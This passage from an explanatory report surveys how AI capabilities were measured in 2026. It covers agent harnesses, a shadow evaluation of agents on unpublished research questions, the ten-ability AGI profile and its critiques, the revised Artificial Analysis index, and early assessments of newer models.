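Two agents may also have different tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) notes that the main official results come from agents that mostly click and type on the screen, while its own harness also lets the agent run commands directly. A single command can rename a thousand files, so a higher score may reflect easier access to the computer rather than greater skill at using it.

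Partial scores are still informative when the conditions match. OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, while scoring seven points higher. But the full-completion rate matters more to a user who needs the whole task finished correctly.

### Two unpublished research questions

Research has even less of a fixed target than office work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of a good, unpublished machine-learning paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agents could not have read the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question. The usual alternatives are narrow tasks with a checkable answer, which leave out open-ended work, and blind peer review, which the researchers consider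 overstretched and inconsistent.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each paper. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results because the agents had not made substantial progress on the research questions. A repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that agents can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with other critical parts.

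Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The graders may also have favoured their own approach, and stronger models have come out since. The result is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do. A program can confirm that code runs, but someone has to judge whether an experiment answers the question. The AI proofs of 2026 required less of that judgement because the conjecture fixed in advance what would count as an answer.

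### A profile of ten abilities

Testing a model on tasks sampled from the economy doesn't show which abilities it lacks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes testing those abilities one by one. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, the paper adapts Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century of factor analysis.

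The profile has ten parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total, and 100% would mean AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory storage among the weakest areas. These scores are now old, but no profile of the leading models of late 2026 seems to be public. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a November 2026 paper, still uses the original figures.

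Under this scheme, a perfect ARC-AGI score would be evidence mainly about on-the-spot reasoning, and a perfect FrontierMath score mainly about mathematics. Each of these abilities makes up one tenth of the total.

There are good objections to the total, though fewer to the profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of a simple average because strength in one area can hide a complete absence of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine areas and no ability to store memories would score 90%, although it could not learn a new colleague's name. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, would give the same system zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that, although the ten areas come from an established theory, the researchers had to choose how to adapt the tests, weight the areas and combine the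 results. It also points out that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

As with Chollet's argument from intelligence tests, nobody has shown that what holds for human abilities also holds for machines. The profile is still useful as a list of things to check, because it would have shown that GPT-5 lacked an ability almost every worker relies on.

### Artificial Analysis rebuilds its index

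Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index, which companies often cite when they release a model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known set of science questions on which models were already scoring near the maximum, and added private tests "to prevent gaming". On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5, a larger revision in which 60% of the index comes from tests with private tasks or unpublished answers. The index now has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions.

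The test closest to ordinary office work is AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%. It follows business projects over several simulated weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, which makes it much messier than GDPval. However, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology, a model starts each task without its own earlier work and receives no feedback along the way. A person on the same project would have to remember what they decided in the first week and deal with the consequences of their mistakes. AI models also judge the results. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to limit favouritism, but this may not prevent the kind of overestimate that the Center for AI Safety found.

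Claude Opus 5.5 led the index's first version 5 results with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Astra beat Opus 5.5 on research-level physics, 72% to 61%, but trailed it on the coding test FrontierCode, 42% to 46%. Opus 5.5's index score ranged from 35 to 58 depending on its effort setting, and the top setting cost ten times as much as the lowest.

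Scores from different versions of the index are hard to compare. Astra had 61 points on an earlier version, and Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that changes in score between versions may come from the tests as well as the models. With version 5, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tests probably explain much of this increase. Heavy tuning for public benchmarks could also widen the gap, but the gap is widest on two tests whose questions are public.

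### Early assessments of the newest models

Companies released several stronger models within weeks of the revision. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and put its score at 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Fable 5.2 scored 1830 on GDPval-AA, somewhat below the older Opus 5.5.

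The most relevant early test is Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which gave six models, including the two in its title, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although the six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the result is direct evidence that a perfect score on unfamiliar games does not guarantee acceptable work. Epoch chose both the tasks and the standard, so the result may not hold for other employers, and a model that falls short of an employee can still be very useful.

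The blogger Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he still does most of his work with Opus 5.5. This is one experienced user's impression, but it is consistent with other users' complaints that the model stops during long tasks.

### Narrow ability, or broad ability held back

These uneven results may mean that the models' abilities are still narrow. Developers can train a model extensively on work that a program can check, and the model becomes excellent at that work without becoming equally good at design, research or handling a messy project. The gap between Fable 5's results in mathematics and its results on freelance projects fits this interpretation, as do the rejected research results.

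The other reading is that the models have broad ability but lack the memory, tools and reliability to use it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence for breadth. The researchers collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. AI improved continuously across most of these tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. However, the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so its results cannot show whether this breadth extends to video editing or architecture.

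Limited memory holds models back in some cases, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses showed. Tools matter too, and better software for the agents was one of the changes between the early and later freelance results.

Reliability is a weaker explanation for the freelance results, where the type of work seems to matter more than the number of chances to make a mistake. If a model had a 2% chance of a fatal mistake for every hour the work would take a person, it would finish 96% of two-hour projects but only 55% of thirty-hour ones. The Center for AI Safety instead found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with project length. Current models can finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

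A lack of tools also doesn't easily explain the research study's results, because the agents had enough time, money and software to do all the engineering. They may have lost track of what they had learned over six days, but the simpler explanation is that they were poor at deciding what would answer the question. Better memory and software could therefore raise scores on many kinds of office work fairly quickly and still leave models weak at open-ended research.
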